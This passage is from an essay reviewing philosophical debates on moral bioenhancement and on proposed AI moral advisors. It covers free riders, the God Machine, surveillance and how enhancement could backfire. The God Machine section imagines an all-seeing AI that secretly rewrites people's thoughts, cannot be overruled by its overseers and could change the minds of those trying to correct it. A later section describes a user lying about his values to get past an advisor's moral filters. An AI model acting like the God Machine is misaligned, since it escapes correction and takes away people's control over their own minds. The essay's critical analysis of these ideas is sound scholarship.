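Glannon (2018) points out in *Moral Enhancement as a Collective Action Problem* that even an open programme would need enormous cooperation. The drugs would have to affect most people's brains in similar ways, which is doubtful given the conflicting results for oxytocin. Many healthy people would have to join trials that might expose them to unreasonable risks. Most of the population would then have to take the treatment, and the project would fail if enough people opted out.

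The trials would have to be very large. If a treatment caused a serious side effect in one person in 10,000, giving it to everyone in a world of eight billion would harm 800,000 people. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was no higher than this, researchers would need to treat about 30,000 volunteers without seeing a case. Patients may accept such a risk for the chance of a cure, a reason healthy volunteers would not have.

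People would also be tempted to opt out, because each person bears the side effects of his own treatment, while everybody, including people who refuse, benefits from a slightly safer world. Someone who cared only about himself would want everyone else to be treated but would refuse treatment himself.

People who took the treatment might also be easier to exploit. In a 2012 paper that Vagena (2018) translated into Greek as *Ηθική Ενίσχυση, Ελευθερία και το Μηχάνημα του Θεού*, Savulescu and Persson acknowledge that antidepressants acting on serotonin may have this effect. People who are already generous might refuse a treatment that would make them more so if they expected their untreated neighbours to take advantage of them.

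Compulsion is the obvious way to deal with free riders, which is why governments use it to collect taxes. Glannon objects that it would take away people's freedom. But his account fits a lone attacker less well than a problem like climate change, where the cooperation of a majority might be enough.

### The freedom to fall

Harris fears that moral bioenhancement would take away people's freedom to do wrong. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, he quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks good behaviour is a choice only if the person could have behaved badly, and writes that "There is no virtue in doing what you must." If a treatment guaranteed good conduct, people would therefore deserve no credit for it.

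Persson and Savulescu reply that some people are already so decent that they could not bring themselves to do what they consider wrong. We don't think of them as robots, or as less free than people who sometimes give in to temptation. Moral bioenhancement would make more people like them, and those who were enhanced would act for the same reasons the best people do now.

Persson and Savulescu also offer a dilemma. If we can be free even when prior causes fully determine what we do, a treatment that changes some of those causes need not make us less free. If freedom instead requires that nothing fully determines our choices, no treatment could determine them either, and it would sometimes fail.

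The 2012 paper describes an imaginary Oxford mathematics professor called John, who passes a beggar at the entrance to his college every day. She asks for 50 pence towards a night's shelter. John looks away and spends his money on expensive claret. Then he starts taking a drug that makes him better at imagining other people's suffering. He gives the beggar an apple, but no money, because he thinks she would spend it unwisely. The drug's effect seems modest, but John acts on reasons he understands and still makes the decision himself.

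Whether moral bioenhancement leaves people free depends on what the treatment does. In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, a reply to Harris, Douglas allows that a treatment might restrict someone's freedom if it gave him a powerful new desire to donate to charity, but he distinguishes this from a treatment that reduces emotional bias or weakens a temptation to act against what the person sincerely believes is right. In *Reply to Commentaries*, Savulescu, Douglas and Persson say that enhancement is most likely to preserve autonomy when the person freely chooses it and it weakens a desire that was limiting his autonomy. They add that enhancement could sometimes be justified even when it undermines autonomy.

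A man who hates his own violent temper and takes a drug to control it meets both conditions. A committed attacker would meet neither, because he has not chosen the treatment and, if he sincerely believes that humanity should die, it would have to change or override that belief. So the kinds of enhancement that are easiest to reconcile with freedom are the least useful against him.

Harris noticed a similar tension in Persson and Savulescu's own work. In his 2016 reply, he complains that they first asked for enhancement that would *ensure* nobody caused a catastrophe, but later spoke only of improving people's motivation. These aims do conflict, because if a treatment leaves people able to choose mass murder, some may still choose it.

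Even if a treatment reduces freedom, that may not be enough reason to reject it. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, argues that defenders of the freedom to fall still have to explain why it is worth more than the good behaviour people would gain by losing it. Harris's case is weakest if the alternative is the death of billions. Any value in being able to release a pandemic is tiny compared with the lives of the victims, who would also lose all their freedom.

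Sparrow thinks this debate overlooks the relationship between those who give the treatment and those who receive it. A teacher has to be ready to justify moral lessons with reasons, and the pupil can argue back, at least in principle. Someone who drugs another person without consent treats him as an object to adjust. Sparrow believes this makes the person less free, even if a lesson would have produced the same change in his brain.

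Parents do much of their moral teaching through praise, habit and punishment before children can argue, so the contrast is less sharp than Sparrow suggests. Pugh considers a similar objection based on relationships between people. He finds that it avoids one powerful criticism of Harris but fits less well with the philosopher Neil Levy's "parity principle". The principle is, roughly, that changing someone's brain directly is no worse in itself than producing the same change through his surroundings. Still, a child can grow up to reject what his parents taught him, while someone who has taken a compulsory drug may no longer want to reject the change it made.

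### The God Machine

Savulescu and Persson imagined the God Machine to test how much the freedom to do terrible things is worth. The 2012 paper that Vagena translated sets the story in 2050. Genetic engineers have altered human embryos so that every neuron contains a tiny signalling device. Each time a neuron fires, it emits an electromagnetic signal, and invisible light of the same frequency can control the neuron from outside. A worldwide network, which has replaced the mobile phone network, collects the signals and sends them to powerful computers.

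The God Machine is the most powerful of these, and it teaches and improves itself. It monitors every person's thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions, and can alter them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. It acts only if the harm to a sentient being would exceed a certain threshold, and does nothing about small lies or infidelity. If somebody forms an intention to murder an innocent person and is certain to act on it, the machine intervenes and the would-be murderer "changes his mind". By 2050 it rarely has to intervene, because people have also received moral enhancement and almost never choose to do wrong.

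Persson and Savulescu do not consider the machine itself a form of moral enhancement, since it blocks bad decisions without improving anyone's motives. They doubt that anyone will build it in the foreseeable future, if ever.

They defend it with an argument from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Imagine that a mechanism in your brain would force you to make the right decision if you were about to make the wrong one. You decide rightly on your own, so the mechanism does nothing. You could not have decided otherwise, yet you seem to deserve as much credit as anyone else. Similarly, someone who wants to stay in a room and doesn't know the door is locked stays there freely.

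Harris answers with the case of a man whose government has secretly cancelled his passport. He may never try to travel and never find out, but he has lost something. Harris also imagines that the machine replaces a dying patient's hoard of painkillers with sugar pills. The patient may die naturally without taking them, but she has still lost the power to decide when to die.

Both sides are partly right, because they are asking different questions. Frankfurt's example suggests that people could still deserve praise under the God Machine, while Harris's examples suggest that they would have fewer options than they thought, like someone who willingly stays in a room without knowing it is locked.

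Harris also objects that people could no longer learn from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply, convincingly, that they could still learn from petty theft and tax evasion, and that nobody's moral education is worth the torture of a child. They quote Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who asks why humanity should know good and evil "when it costs so much".

Harris also asked who would regulate or review the machine, and their answer to this is less convincing. They suggest that an elected assembly could review it regularly and decide borderline cases. But killing and torturing innocent people would stay on the forbidden list permanently, and some other actions would stay permanently on the permitted list. If members of the assembly were about to move one of these actions, the machine would interfere with their decision. So on the most important questions, the assembly could not overrule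 the machine it is supposed to control.

Harris also doubts that the machine would keep to its instructions. He thinks it would have to think for itself to tell right from wrong, and might reason its way to something monstrous. For example, it might conclude that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and engineer all future children to have neither. This example is far-fetched, but if such a machine did make a moral mistake, it could also change the minds of the people who wanted to correct it.

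Sparrow argues that the God Machine would make people unfree even if it never intervened. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as not living under another's domination. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still a slave, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. The machine could use the same techniques to control any motive, not just the wish to murder. Rakić and Ćirković call it a "police machine" and observe that a God who left people free to sin would be less intrusive. They also warn that the longer a means of repression exists, the more likely somebody is to use it disastrously.

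Ordinary governments have armies and police, so they too could interfere much more than they do. On Pettit's account, such power need not dominate people if they can contest and control it. Contesting and controlling the God Machine would be very difficult because nobody notices when it acts, whereas someone the police wrongly arrest at least knows he has something to contest.

Savulescu and Persson mainly reply that the gain would be very large and the loss of freedom small, since the law already forbids murder and the machine would only make it impossible. Specker and colleagues quote their conclusion that any loss "would be outweighed by the fact that there are no victims". The philosopher David DeGrazia agrees that we should not exaggerate the value of freedom, but Bronstein doubts that moral perfection is worth so much autonomy.

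If the machine worked exactly as described, Savulescu and Persson would have the better argument, because people have no right to commit atrocities and their victims have a great deal to lose. But the story stipulates that the machine never makes a mistake and that nobody extends its list of forbidden acts. Sparrow says we can therefore learn little from it about more ordinary technologies. He expects governments would find it much easier to make people docile than to make them act for the right reasons. Before trusting a government with such power, we would need strong democratic institutions and citizens who respected one another's rights. Sparrow wonders whether a society with both would still need moral enhancement.

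### How much watching would compulsion need?

The God Machine is itself a surveillance system, so it offers no way to avoid mass surveillance. It is far more intrusive than Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, whose cameras record what people say and do, because it also reads what they think. In some ways it would be gentler, since no human officer would watch anybody and nobody would go to prison for a plan. But it would also depend on a compulsory programme of its own, because it could read only people whose parents had accepted the genetic alteration. Officials would have to find every pregnancy, and the machine still could not read adults born before the programme began.

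The state would have to know who had taken a compulsory drug, even though the drug itself would not reveal what people were thinking. How much monitoring this required would depend mainly on how long each dose lasted. If one injection in childhood worked for life, the authorities could use registers much like those they already keep for vaccines. They would also need to catch forged certificates and doctors who only pretended to give the injection.

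A daily pill would be much harder to enforce. In the Australian sertraline trial, only about a quarter of the men, who had all volunteered, were still taking their tablets regularly after a year. Health workers sometimes watch tuberculosis patients swallow each dose. Watching each of eight billion people do this for two minutes a day would take about 33 million observers working eight hours a day with no days off. A yearly two-minute injection would need only about 90,000. Governments could use cameras or blood tests instead, but that would be another system of mass monitoring.

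A blood test would also show only that the drug was present, not that it had changed the person's motives. The police would still have to watch for attackers whom the treatment had failed to change. If people could use the test to prove their good character, a careful attacker would have a reason to take the drug, especially if he expected it not to work on him.

The best argument for compulsion as a substitute for surveillance is that it might narrow the search for potential attackers. If 99 per cent of people complied and the treatment nearly always worked, the police could concentrate on the 80 million who had not complied, and everyone else would have more privacy. But even if all 8,000 potential attackers were among those 80 million, 9,999 out of every 10,000 people under suspicion would be harmless. Some would have refused for religious reasons, and others because they distrusted the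 government. Refusers who went into hiding would be as hard to find as the secret laboratories that surveillance was supposed to detect.

A compulsory programme could therefore be less intrusive than the Panopticon in daily life, but only if the treatment were long-lasting and so reliable that the police could stop watching the people who had received it. No existing treatment is close to being that durable or reliable. If the treatment wore off or often failed, people would have to accept both the drug and the cameras. Even with a lasting, reliable treatment, the state would have altered the minds of billions of people who were never going to attack anyone, which cameras do not do.

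## Could moral bioenhancement make catastrophe more likely?

Moral bioenhancement could raise the risk of catastrophe if it distorted people's judgement, made committed attackers more determined, sped up dangerous science, or gave rulers a way to make people obedient. Nobody has observed these effects, since no existing treatment is strong enough to cause them. The evidence is indirect, and it is stronger for some of these dangers than for others.

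### Strengthening one capacity at a time

In *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2015) expects attempts to improve moral motivation significantly with biomedical treatments to make people's moral judgement worse, an outcome he calls "almost inevitable". He doesn't object to the aim, and accepts that people might respond better to climate change if a treatment could give them the outlook of an environmentalist such as Rachel Carson. But he doubts that any pill or injection would directly produce better judgements.

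Drake (2016), in *Is Moral Bioenhancement Dangerous?*, sets out Agar's reasoning before criticising it. Agar holds that good judgement depends on a balance between capacities, including broad empathy for many people or other beings, deep empathy for a few familiar ones, the ability to reason, and the commitment to act on one's conclusions. In his view, raising a psychopath's empathy to a normal level may restore the balance, but raising a normal person's empathy upsets it. One of his examples is a mother who steals a dialysis machine from a hospital and sells it on eBay to pay for a better education for her child. She cares about her child, as parents should, but gives strangers too little weight.

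Agar applied this reasoning to human extinction in another article, *Moral Bioenhancement and the Utilitarian Catastrophe* (2015). The argument is roughly this:

1. Sustained reflection tends to improve a person's moral capacities together.
2. Drugs and genetic changes would strengthen some of them and leave others almost unchanged.
3. People with unbalanced capacities reason worse about moral questions.
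4. People who reason worse will deal worse with climate change and weapons of mass destruction.
5. Moral bioenhancement is therefore likely to aggravate the threats it is meant to reduce.

According to utilitarianism, people should produce the greatest total wellbeing, counting everybody's equally. Most people who find this attractive are also strongly averse to killing the innocent, which keeps them from following the theory in every case. If a drug greatly increased someone's impartial concern without changing that aversion, he might accept hundreds of millions of deaths, an outcome Drake mentions among Agar's examples, if persuaded that even more people would benefit later.

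Drake replies that Agar has left out people who are unusually good. Capacities such as empathy vary continuously, so someone can have more than the normal amount without having too much. Archbishop Desmond Tutu, who chaired South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation hearings, struggled not to cry aloud at the victims' testimony, and he also wanted white guards and officers to have a chance to show remorse. His empathy seems to have improved his judgement. Women have more empathy than men on average, and one study Drake cites attributes men's lower charitable giving to this difference. A drug that raised the average man's empathy to the average woman's level would be unlikely to do serious harm.

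The comparison between men and women is better evidence than Tutu's example because it covers many ordinary people. Tutu had spent decades as a priest, so we can learn little from his example about how a sudden chemical increase in empathy would affect someone else.

Drake also doubts that normal judgement is a safe standard. He imagines a parent with $160,000 who can spend all of it on four years at MIT, or send the child to Penn State and save $40,000. The savings would vaccinate 2,815 children in sub-Saharan Africa against several deadly diseases, at $14.21 each. Most parents would choose MIT, and few people would blame them, but in Drake's view this choice does far more harm than stealing a dialysis machine. Agar can't defend normal judgement simply by appealing to normal moral intuitions, because Persson and Savulescu argue that those intuitions are unreliable.

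Drake is right that worsening is not "almost inevitable", though he doesn't claim that bioenhancement is safe. There is some evidence that drugs can shift the balance of moral judgement. Carter and Gordon cite a study in which a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, made people's judgements *less* utilitarian, the opposite of what Agar fears. For the harm to exceed the benefit, treatments would have to overshoot in many people or in powerful ones, and doctors would have to miss it. Doctors could catch a common problem by starting with low doses, but a rare one is more worrying because a single person might be able to cause a catastrophe.

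A slight distortion could also matter a great deal in a few people with unusual power. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* argues that total utilitarianism is dangerous when it is the dominant theory among the people guiding development at AI companies. This is similar to Agar's worry that people will follow one moral principle too far, though no drug is involved.

### Attackers who believe they are doing right

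Aum Shinrikyo shows that people can try to kill on a huge scale for reasons they think are good. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that killing people could benefit them by stopping them from accumulating bad karma and sending them to a better rebirth. The cult's attack on the Tokyo subway killed at least 12 people and sickened up to 5,000. Aum also had a more ordinary motive, since it expected a police raid. Torres observes that apocalyptic beliefs can produce a "grandiose sense of moral urgency" which believers use to justify almost any cruelty.

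Ikuo Hayashi, a heart surgeon, released nerve gas on one of the trains. He later said that he hesitated when he looked at the passengers, then went ahead. Stronger empathy might have stopped him, but a stronger commitment to doing what he believed was right would probably have removed the hesitation.

Even greater empathy could make some people more dangerous, depending on their beliefs. Torres asks us to imagine that cockroaches had halved the world's population of wild vertebrates in 40 years and were causing a mass extinction. We would exterminate them, but Torres points out that humans are actually doing these things. Most radical environmentalists reject violence, including members of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, who believe the Earth would be better off without people. But if someone thinks humans matter no more than other animals, and a drug greatly increases their sympathy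 for animals, they might find the case for a virus that kills humans more compelling. They might also feel more sympathy for its human victims, and nobody has tested which effect would be stronger.

A stronger sense of justice has similar risks, because it can make people angrier about wrongs, including imaginary ones. Marvin Heemeyer described his bulldozer attack as a duty, though a better sense of justice might also have helped him realise that his neighbours didn't deserve it. The effect depends on whether the treatment corrects a person's beliefs about who has done wrong or only makes him react more strongly to those beliefs. A treatment that strengthened loyalty to one's own group, as oxytocin may, would be a particularly bad choice for members of a violent cult.

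Strengthening people's commitment to their moral beliefs seems the most dangerous of the changes discussed here. Many people hold beliefs that could justify mass killing but are too lazy, frightened or attached to their families to act on them. Persson and Savulescu want to help people do what they already think is right. That would be good for most people, but it would make those who hold such beliefs more likely to kill.

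### How many new attackers would cancel the benefit?

Moral bioenhancement could increase the number of potential attackers even if it made very few people dangerous. Suppose everybody in the world took a treatment that stopped half of the 8,000 potential attackers in Bostrom's estimate. The total would still rise if the treatment turned more than one in two million people into new potential attackers.

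A voluntary programme would have even less room for error. If 10 per cent of the attackers took the treatment and it worked on half of them, it would stop 400. With four billion other people also taking it, the programme would do more harm than good if it created more than one attacker for every ten million people treated. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was no higher than that, researchers would have to treat 30 million volunteers and find that the treatment had turned none of them into attackers, which would require a way to identify attackers before they attacked.

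The harm might still be small. In the log-uniform model, doubling the number of attackers from 8,000 to 16,000 raises the risk by only about 8 per cent. But if nearly every attempt would fail, doubling the number of attackers roughly doubles the risk. Mistakes therefore do the most harm in the situation where moral enhancement is most useful.

Torres concludes that moral bioenhancement should either be compulsory or be unavailable to the public. A hypothetical example shows how a voluntary programme could be worse than either. Suppose there are 8,000 attackers, of whom 4,000 are callous and 4,000 believe mass killing is right. A treatment would stop half of the callous attackers who took it, but make each believer who took it 25 per cent more likely to succeed. If everybody took it, the danger would fall to the equivalent of 7,000 untreated attackers. But people who care about morality seem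 more likely to volunteer for moral enhancement. If 40 per cent of the believers took the treatment and none of the callous attackers did, the danger would rise to the equivalent of 8,400.

Different numbers could easily reverse this result. If the treatment made the believers 60 per cent more likely to succeed, the compulsory programme would also do more harm than good. A government would need to know the size of both effects before choosing, and no experiment has measured either.

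### Fenton's dilemma

The research needed for moral bioenhancement could also increase the danger before any treatment existed. Persson and Savulescu worry that faster science will arm murderous people, but they admit that moral bioenhancement will require major scientific advances. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, calls this a "damned if you do, damned if you don't" dilemma, because scientists may help someone to destroy humanity if they carry on but will never develop the biomedical remedy if they stop.

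Fenton's solution is to allow cognitive enhancement and the scientific progress it would bring. Persson and Savulescu had compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of a small gain, and said it would be "almost crazy" to enter. Fenton answers that the gain is small only for people whose lives are already very good, and could be enormous for those who live with disease, disability or failed harvests. Fenton adds that stopping scientific progress is risky too, because cleverer scientists might find a way to prevent disastrous climate change.

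Persson and Savulescu replied that even a slight risk of a major catastrophe deserves special weight. This doesn't settle the matter, since Fenton argues that, because of climate change, doing without enhancement might also lead to a major catastrophe. Rakić, in *The current debate*, considers their reply largely successful but says it doesn't answer the objection that moral enhancement depends on cognitive enhancement. He proposes developing the two as a single "integrated neuroenhancement". Carter and Gordon also think the dilemma depends on treating the two as separate aims. Combining them would help if one treatment did both, but a chemist might be able to extract the cognitive part alone.

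The dilemma seems weaker for research on moral enhancement itself than for science in general. A bomb-maker would learn almost nothing from a study of how serotonin affects fairness. Ways of delivering drugs or genes to many people are more worrying. In 2002, Russian forces ended a hostage crisis in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol of powerful opioids, and more than 120 hostages died. Someone could learn how to make a virus that carries a harmful gene into people's brains by studying one that carries a beneficial gene.

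If cognitive enhancement sped up all of science, the danger would depend on how long people had the weapon before they had the remedy. Suppose an easy doomsday weapon is 30 years away, a moral treatment for children is 40 years away, and the treated children need another 20 years to grow up. The dangerous period then lasts 30 years, from year 30 to year 60. Doubling the speed of all research brings the weapon forward to year 15 and the treated adults to year 40, so the dangerous period shrinks to 25 years but starts sooner. Doubling the speed of research on the treatment alone shortens the dangerous period to ten years, from year 30 to year 40.

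### Enhancing the researchers first

Gordon and Ragonese propose something close to that last option. In the first stage, governments would allow new cognitive enhancements only for researchers trying to develop safe moral enhancement. Once they had succeeded, the second stage would begin. Anybody could choose moral enhancement, but only people who had taken it could also have cognitive enhancement. This would also give people who wanted to be cleverer a reason to accept moral enhancement.

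One risk is that a researcher might be evil. Gordon and Ragonese answer that very few people want to destroy humanity, and that psychologists could screen the candidates. If Bostrom's guess is right and the researchers are typical of the population, a team of 1,000 has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of including such a person. But the team might not be typical, because anyone who wanted to misuse the drugs would have a reason to apply. Aum recruited several scientists, and Hayashi was a respected doctor before he joined the group.

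Gordon and Ragonese accept that the drugs might also leak, but think this risk is smaller than the risk of having no moral enhancement. Leaks are very likely if the drugs work, since students already buy attention-deficit medicines without a prescription. A leaked formula would be harder to contain than a leaked batch of pills.

The second stage also relies on the moral treatment working for nearly everyone who takes it. An attacker could accept it to get the cognitive drug, and if the treatment failed, he would become more intelligent without becoming more moral. He might also skip the drug, since AI systems already help non-experts plan work with viruses. The proposal is better than enhancing everyone's intelligence without a moral safeguard, but it controls only one source of dangerous skill, and probably not the fastest-growing one.

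### Rulers who want obedience

A government could call obedience a virtue and use moral bioenhancement to produce it. Soviet psychiatrists set a precedent when they diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", whose supposed symptoms included a delusional wish to reform society, and forced them to take antipsychotic drugs. They could do this only to people the authorities had already singled out. A compulsory moral enhancement programme would reach everyone, and it would already have officials, factories and a legal principle that the state may correct its citizens' motives.

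Even a fair programme could distort politics. Gordon and Ragonese report two of Sparrow's worries: that ranking people as morally better or worse conflicts with equality, and that the enhanced might hold too much political power. They reply that these risks are smaller if anyone may volunteer. But people who distrusted the government would be among the least likely to volunteer, so an official preference for the enhanced could exclude much of the opposition.

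Torres imagines that a malevolent demagogue might take over a benevolent world government and turn it into a lasting dictatorship. Moral enhancement could make this more likely if it made people more agreeable, but less likely if it made them readier to resist injustice. Greater obedience could also increase the danger of nuclear war. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported a warning of American missiles as a false alarm, although he couldn't confirm that it was one. A more obedient officer might have reported an attack.

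Moral bioenhancement would do more harm than good if rulers could control its effects and the public could neither detect nor reverse them. This seems the most serious danger in this section because it doesn't require a drug that improves morality. A drug that made people passive would be enough, and existing sedatives do this crudely.

### Kindness among people who stay the same

There is little evidence that unenhanced people could exploit enhanced people, and people can become kinder without becoming gullible. But the treatment could raise the risk of catastrophic misuse if it made people who guard dangerous materials too trusting. For example, a DNA supplier who gave every suspicious customer the benefit of the doubt could cause more harm than thousands of generous voters could undo.

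A similar problem arises between countries. If one country's leaders took a treatment that made mass killing unbearable to them, a hostile rival might stop fearing nuclear retaliation and strike first. The treatment would reduce the danger only if it made both sides less likely to attack, or if the treated leaders could convince their rival that they would still retaliate.

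## How would an AI moral advisor work?

An AI moral advisor would offer its user facts, warnings, questions or recommendations, all of which the user could ignore. It would not change the user's brain chemistry. Savulescu co-wrote three of the four proposals described below. The proposals differ mainly in where the advisor gets its moral values and whether it recommends an action or helps users reach their own decision.

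O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, give the example of Flora, who cares about animals and the environment. She can't decide what to order for lunch because she doesn't know whether fish feel pain or which dish took the most resources to produce. O'Neill and her co-authors deliberately consider only people like Flora, who want to become more moral by their own standards. The other proposals also work best for such people, which is a problem if the user is planning mass murder.

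### Monitoring, prompting and advising

Savulescu and Maslen proposed an AI that would monitor its users, prompt them to reflect and advise them on what to do in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence* (2015). As Lara (2021) explains in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, the user would choose values from a list and rank them. The system would also collect information about the user's body and surroundings, because tiredness, hunger, heat and noise can all affect moral judgement. If a manager who had slept only three hours was about to dismiss an employee, the system might suggest waiting until the next day.

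The system could also take the user through a series of questions. The examples O'Neill and colleagues quote include whether the act would cross a line the user had promised not to cross, and whether the user expects to feel shame or remorse afterwards. Finally, the system would recommend the action that best fitted the user's ranking of values.

Savulescu and Maslen think this design avoids a problem with some biomedical treatments. People disagree about what is right, so a drug that pushed everyone's motives in the same direction would seem wrong to some of them. An AI advisor tailors its advice to each person's values, so people don't have to agree. But it has to monitor them constantly, which reduces their privacy.

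### An ideal observer with the user's values

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) bases its design on the philosopher Roderick Firth's theory of what moral statements mean. On Firth's theory, an act is right if an "ideal observer" would react to it in a certain way, for example with approval. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture all of them at once. It has no personal stake, feels no distorting emotions and never contradicts itself, but is otherwise like a normal person.

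No human is like this, but Giubilini and Savulescu think software could come closer. Their one large change is that the user supplies the moral principles, so the advisor's conclusions take the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". The principles also determine which facts the advisor needs. If someone wants to protect the environment and is holding an empty cup, the advisor would find out what the cup is made of and what happens to the rubbish from the nearest bin.

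Many people couldn't state their moral principles precisely, so the advisor might ask what they consider morally appropriate in various situations and work out rules from their answers. Users could also choose a ready-made advisor. A Catholic who wanted to follow the Church's teaching could use one that Catholic experts had programmed, while a strict utilitarian could use one that considered only expected utility. The advisor might then rank several options by how well each met the user's standards.

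The advice would sometimes be unwelcome, as when a utilitarian learns that her principles require her to give away half her income. Giubilini and Savulescu count this as a benefit, because she would have to reconsider either her principles or her habits. She might settle on giving away a third of it, but the advisor would have no independent standard for judging whether that was a reasonable compromise or a convenient excuse.

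Giubilini and Savulescu say that people fall short morally because they lack information, misapply their own principles, or know what is right and fail to do it. Their advisor would help mainly with the first two. Persson and Savulescu had told John Harris that better knowledge doesn't ensure the motive to act on it, and the same objection applies to the advisor Savulescu proposed with Giubilini. An advisor might suggest ways to arouse compassion or anger at injustice, but the user would have to want to follow the suggestions.

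Users could inspect an AI moral advisor from outside, which gives it an advantage over a drug. Someone who takes a drug that changes their motives has to judge the change with those changed motives. Giubilini and Savulescu admit that this advantage is limited, because users would judge the advice by the same values they had given the advisor.

### Questions instead of verdicts

Lara objects that users of such an advisor would learn very little. After entering their values, they would only have to accept or reject the result, which they could do without understanding how it followed from those values. If the advisor stopped working, they would probably decide as badly as before. He adds that people who trusted the advisor might become even less willing to question the values they had given it.

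His alternative, SocrAI, develops an assistant that he designed with Jan Deckers. The user begins by giving a tentative answer to a moral question. SocrAI then tests the answer in several ways:

- whether its factual claims are true
- whether its key words have a clear meaning
- whether the conclusion follows from the reasons
- what the main ethical theories imply about the case

The advisor presents the weaknesses in the user's answer as questions, and the user revises or defends the answer. The aim is for people who practise this long enough to reason better on their own.

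SocrAI would have no moral principles of its own beyond these standards of good reasoning. Lara would give it no human or animal form and no simulated emotions, so that users don't become attached to it. It could use virtual reality to show how a situation looks to someone else. Lara wants this to produce only "cognitive" empathy, an understanding of what other people think and feel that need not include a wish to help them.

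A critic might say that this would teach people to argue better for any conclusion they liked. Lara replies that many widely accepted moral positions would fail if people had to make them consistent, precise and factually sound. That is probably true of many prejudices, which often rest on false beliefs. But a person can have a cruel aim that is consistent and involves no factual mistakes.

### A model of the user

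*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) criticises the earlier designs for treating a person's values as fixed. It suggests training a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on information about one person, and calls this hypothetical system iSAGE. The training data might include the user's reflections on ethics, social media posts, answers to questionnaires, conversations about moral dilemmas and records of behaviour. iSAGE could also connect to email, calendars, financial data and fitness trackers.

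From this, iSAGE would infer what the user actually values and how those values have changed. It might report that someone who made the user's past choices probably puts loyalty above success, and would therefore choose one option over another. It would also give its reasons and degree of confidence.

Giubilini and colleagues imagine a user called Alex, who cares about her family but has started a job with long hours and frequent travel. iSAGE detects from her calendar that her visits home are becoming rarer and suggests video calls before her next trips. It also shows her that career and success have become more important to her over the past year, so that she can decide whether she wants to be that sort of person.

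Studies suggest that language models can infer some preferences from personal information, but Giubilini and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested this for moral guidance. Past behaviour is also an ambiguous guide to values. Alex may travel because she has become more ambitious, or because her parents need the money.

### A scientist with a hazardous method

Suppose a virologist called Maria has found a method that would help vaccine makers but could also help someone make a weapon. She can publish it in full, share the details only with vetted vaccine makers, or keep it secret.

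She tells Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor that she cares only about saving lives. It estimates that full publication would lead to vaccines that save 2,000 people, but would create a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills 50 million. That is an average of 5,000 deaths, so publication would on average kill 3,000 more people than it saves. Sharing the method only with vetted companies would save 1,500 people and create a 1 in 1 million chance of the same attack. That is an average of 50 deaths, so restricted sharing would on average save 1,450 more people than it kills. The advisor therefore ranks restricted sharing first, secrecy second and full publication last.

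These figures are invented, and different ones could easily change the advice. If full publication created only a 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack, it would save 1,500 lives on average and rank first. Firth's ideal observer would know how likely an attack was, but real software would have to rely on a guess. The advice also depends on Maria's values. If she had put scientific openness above all else, the advisor would have recommended publishing regardless of the risk.

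SocrAI would first ask Maria what she thinks she should do. If she says she should publish because science should be open, it might ask whether openness requires giving every detail to everyone or only enough for other experts to check the result. It might also ask what evidence she has that vaccine makers need the full method, and why she once advised a colleague to withhold something similar. SocrAI would not give a verdict, so Maria might understand her decision much better and still make the wrong one.

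iSAGE would look at Maria's record. It might find that she had urged caution in several earlier cases, but that since losing a grant she had written much more about getting credit before her rivals. It could tell her that her earlier self would probably have withheld the details. This might be exactly what she needed to hear, since ambition is easy to mistake for a principle. But if she had always published everything, iSAGE would probably predict that she would do so again, and her consistency wouldn't make publication any safer.

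### If the user wants a catastrophe

Suppose that Maria's colleague Paul has the same method and wants as many people as possible to die. If he gave this aim to an advisor that only applied its user's values, the software would reverse Maria's ranking. It would put full publication first because that would cause the most deaths, and restricted sharing last because that would save the most lives.

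A more effective advisor would also make Paul more consistent, and therefore more dangerous. People who intend to do terrible things are sometimes tired, badly informed or held back by pity. Ikuo Hayashi, for example, hesitated before releasing nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. An advisor without emotions, built to stop passing feelings from distorting its user's judgement, would treat that hesitation as a mistake.

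Giubilini and Savulescu accept that their basic design would work equally well with the values "of a saint or a psychopath", so they propose "moral filters" to limit which values it accepts. A group of moral experts could help choose the filters, and the advisor would not give advice about killing or stealing, for example. The filters would sometimes be too strict, since killing can be justified in defence of others, but Giubilini and Savulescu think such cases are rare and users could still decide for themselves.

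Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, point out that choosing what an advisor should filter out is itself a moral stance. An advisor with filters no longer simply applies the user's values. This is a serious problem for questions such as abortion or assisted dying, but not for mass murder, which almost every moral tradition forbids. Giubilini and Savulescu can therefore give up strict neutrality about mass murder and lose very little.

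The larger problem is that even if filters stopped the advisor from helping Paul, he could still go ahead without it. Giubilini and Savulescu say that when their advisor can't help, users are no worse off than if they hadn't used it. That is reassuring for Maria, but in Paul's case it means the advisor has not reduced the danger at all. Paul could also lie and claim to value open science above everything else. The advisor would then recommend full publication, and a filter that checked only his stated values would not block the recommendation.

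SocrAI might do better if Paul's plan rested on a mistake. If he believed that a pandemic would spare his fellow believers, questions about how diseases spread might shake his confidence. But he might be a negative utilitarian who thinks ending humanity is the only way to end suffering. SocrAI could explain why most philosophers reject this view, but its neutrality would prevent it from telling him he was wrong. It might even help him repair the gaps in his argument. Lara and Deckers also want their assistant to advise users on how to carry out their decisions, and that advice would clearly need a filter for someone like Paul.

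Lara admits that only people who to some extent share Socrates's belief in examining their lives would be willing to use SocrAI. Someone still unsure about violence might use it, but a person who has already decided on violence has little reason to answer its questions.

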